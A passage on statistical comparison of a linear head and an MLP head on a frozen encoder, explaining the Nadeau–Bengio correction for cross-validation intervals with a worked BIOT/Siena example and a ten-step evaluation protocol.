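The test on 1,000 items treats the two trained heads as fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen after retraining them on other examples. Cross-validation gives some evidence of this, but the results from different folds aren't independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so an unusual group of examples affects several folds at once. The ordinary confidence interval formula ignores this and gives intervals that are too narrow.

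Nadeau and Bengio proposed a simple correction in 2003. Let $d_1, \dots, d_J$ be the differences between the two heads on $J$ splits, with variance $s^2$. The ordinary formula for the squared standard error of their mean is $s^2/J$. The corrected one is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s^2 .$$

The extra term comes from the correlation $\rho$ between the results of two splits. The mean over $J$ splits has variance $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/J\right)$, while $s^2$ estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. Nadeau and Bengio approximate $\rho$ by the share of the data in the test set, which turns the second term into $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. The true correlation may be higher or lower, so the corrected interval is approximate too.

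Before tuning, adaptation improved BIOT on Siena by an average of 9.2 points across five groups of test patients, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The ordinary 95% interval is 2.3 to 16.2, which excludes zero. Correcting for the size of the test sets, which were 0.347 times as large as the training sets, widens the interval to −2.3 to 20.7. This includes zero, so it is unclear whether adaptation helped.

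The correction also keeps researchers from overstating precision by repeating random splits. With 100 splits that each hold out 20% of the data, the ordinary standard error is $0.10s$ and the corrected one is $0.51s$. Adding more splits can't bring the corrected error below $0.50s$, because the splits reuse the same examples.

### A protocol

1. Before training anything, choose the metric and the margin that would matter. Divide the data by patient, speaker or source into five folds. In each round, use one fold for testing and hold out some groups from the other four for validation.
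2. Load the encoder, confirm that the pretrained weights are in place, and reproduce one published score. Switch off dropout, then save one vector per input, with a note of the layer and pooling.
3. Estimate means, standard deviations and any PCA from the training part of each round. Offer both heads the same choice of scaling.
4. Fit logistic regression to convergence with penalties $\lambda$ that cover at least six powers of ten. Widen the range if the best one is at the edge.
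5. Give the MLP the same number of trials, spread over hidden width, learning rate and weight decay, with early stopping. Select the settings of both heads on the validation groups.
6. Train the selected MLP with at least three seeds in each round, and average the seeds' scores. Use each test fold only after all choices are final.
7. Subtract the linear head's score from the MLP's in each round. Calculate the mean difference and the corrected 95% and 90% intervals. With a single fixed test set, use the table of disagreements instead, or resample patients if they contribute several items each.
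8. Call the MLP better if the 95% interval lies above zero, and the heads equivalent if the 90% interval lies within the margin. If neither is true, report the comparison as unresolved.
9. To make a claim about the encoder, repeat the steps with a random encoder and with a simple description of the input.
10. Publish both heads' absolute scores, the settings tried, the time each head took and the prediction for every test item.
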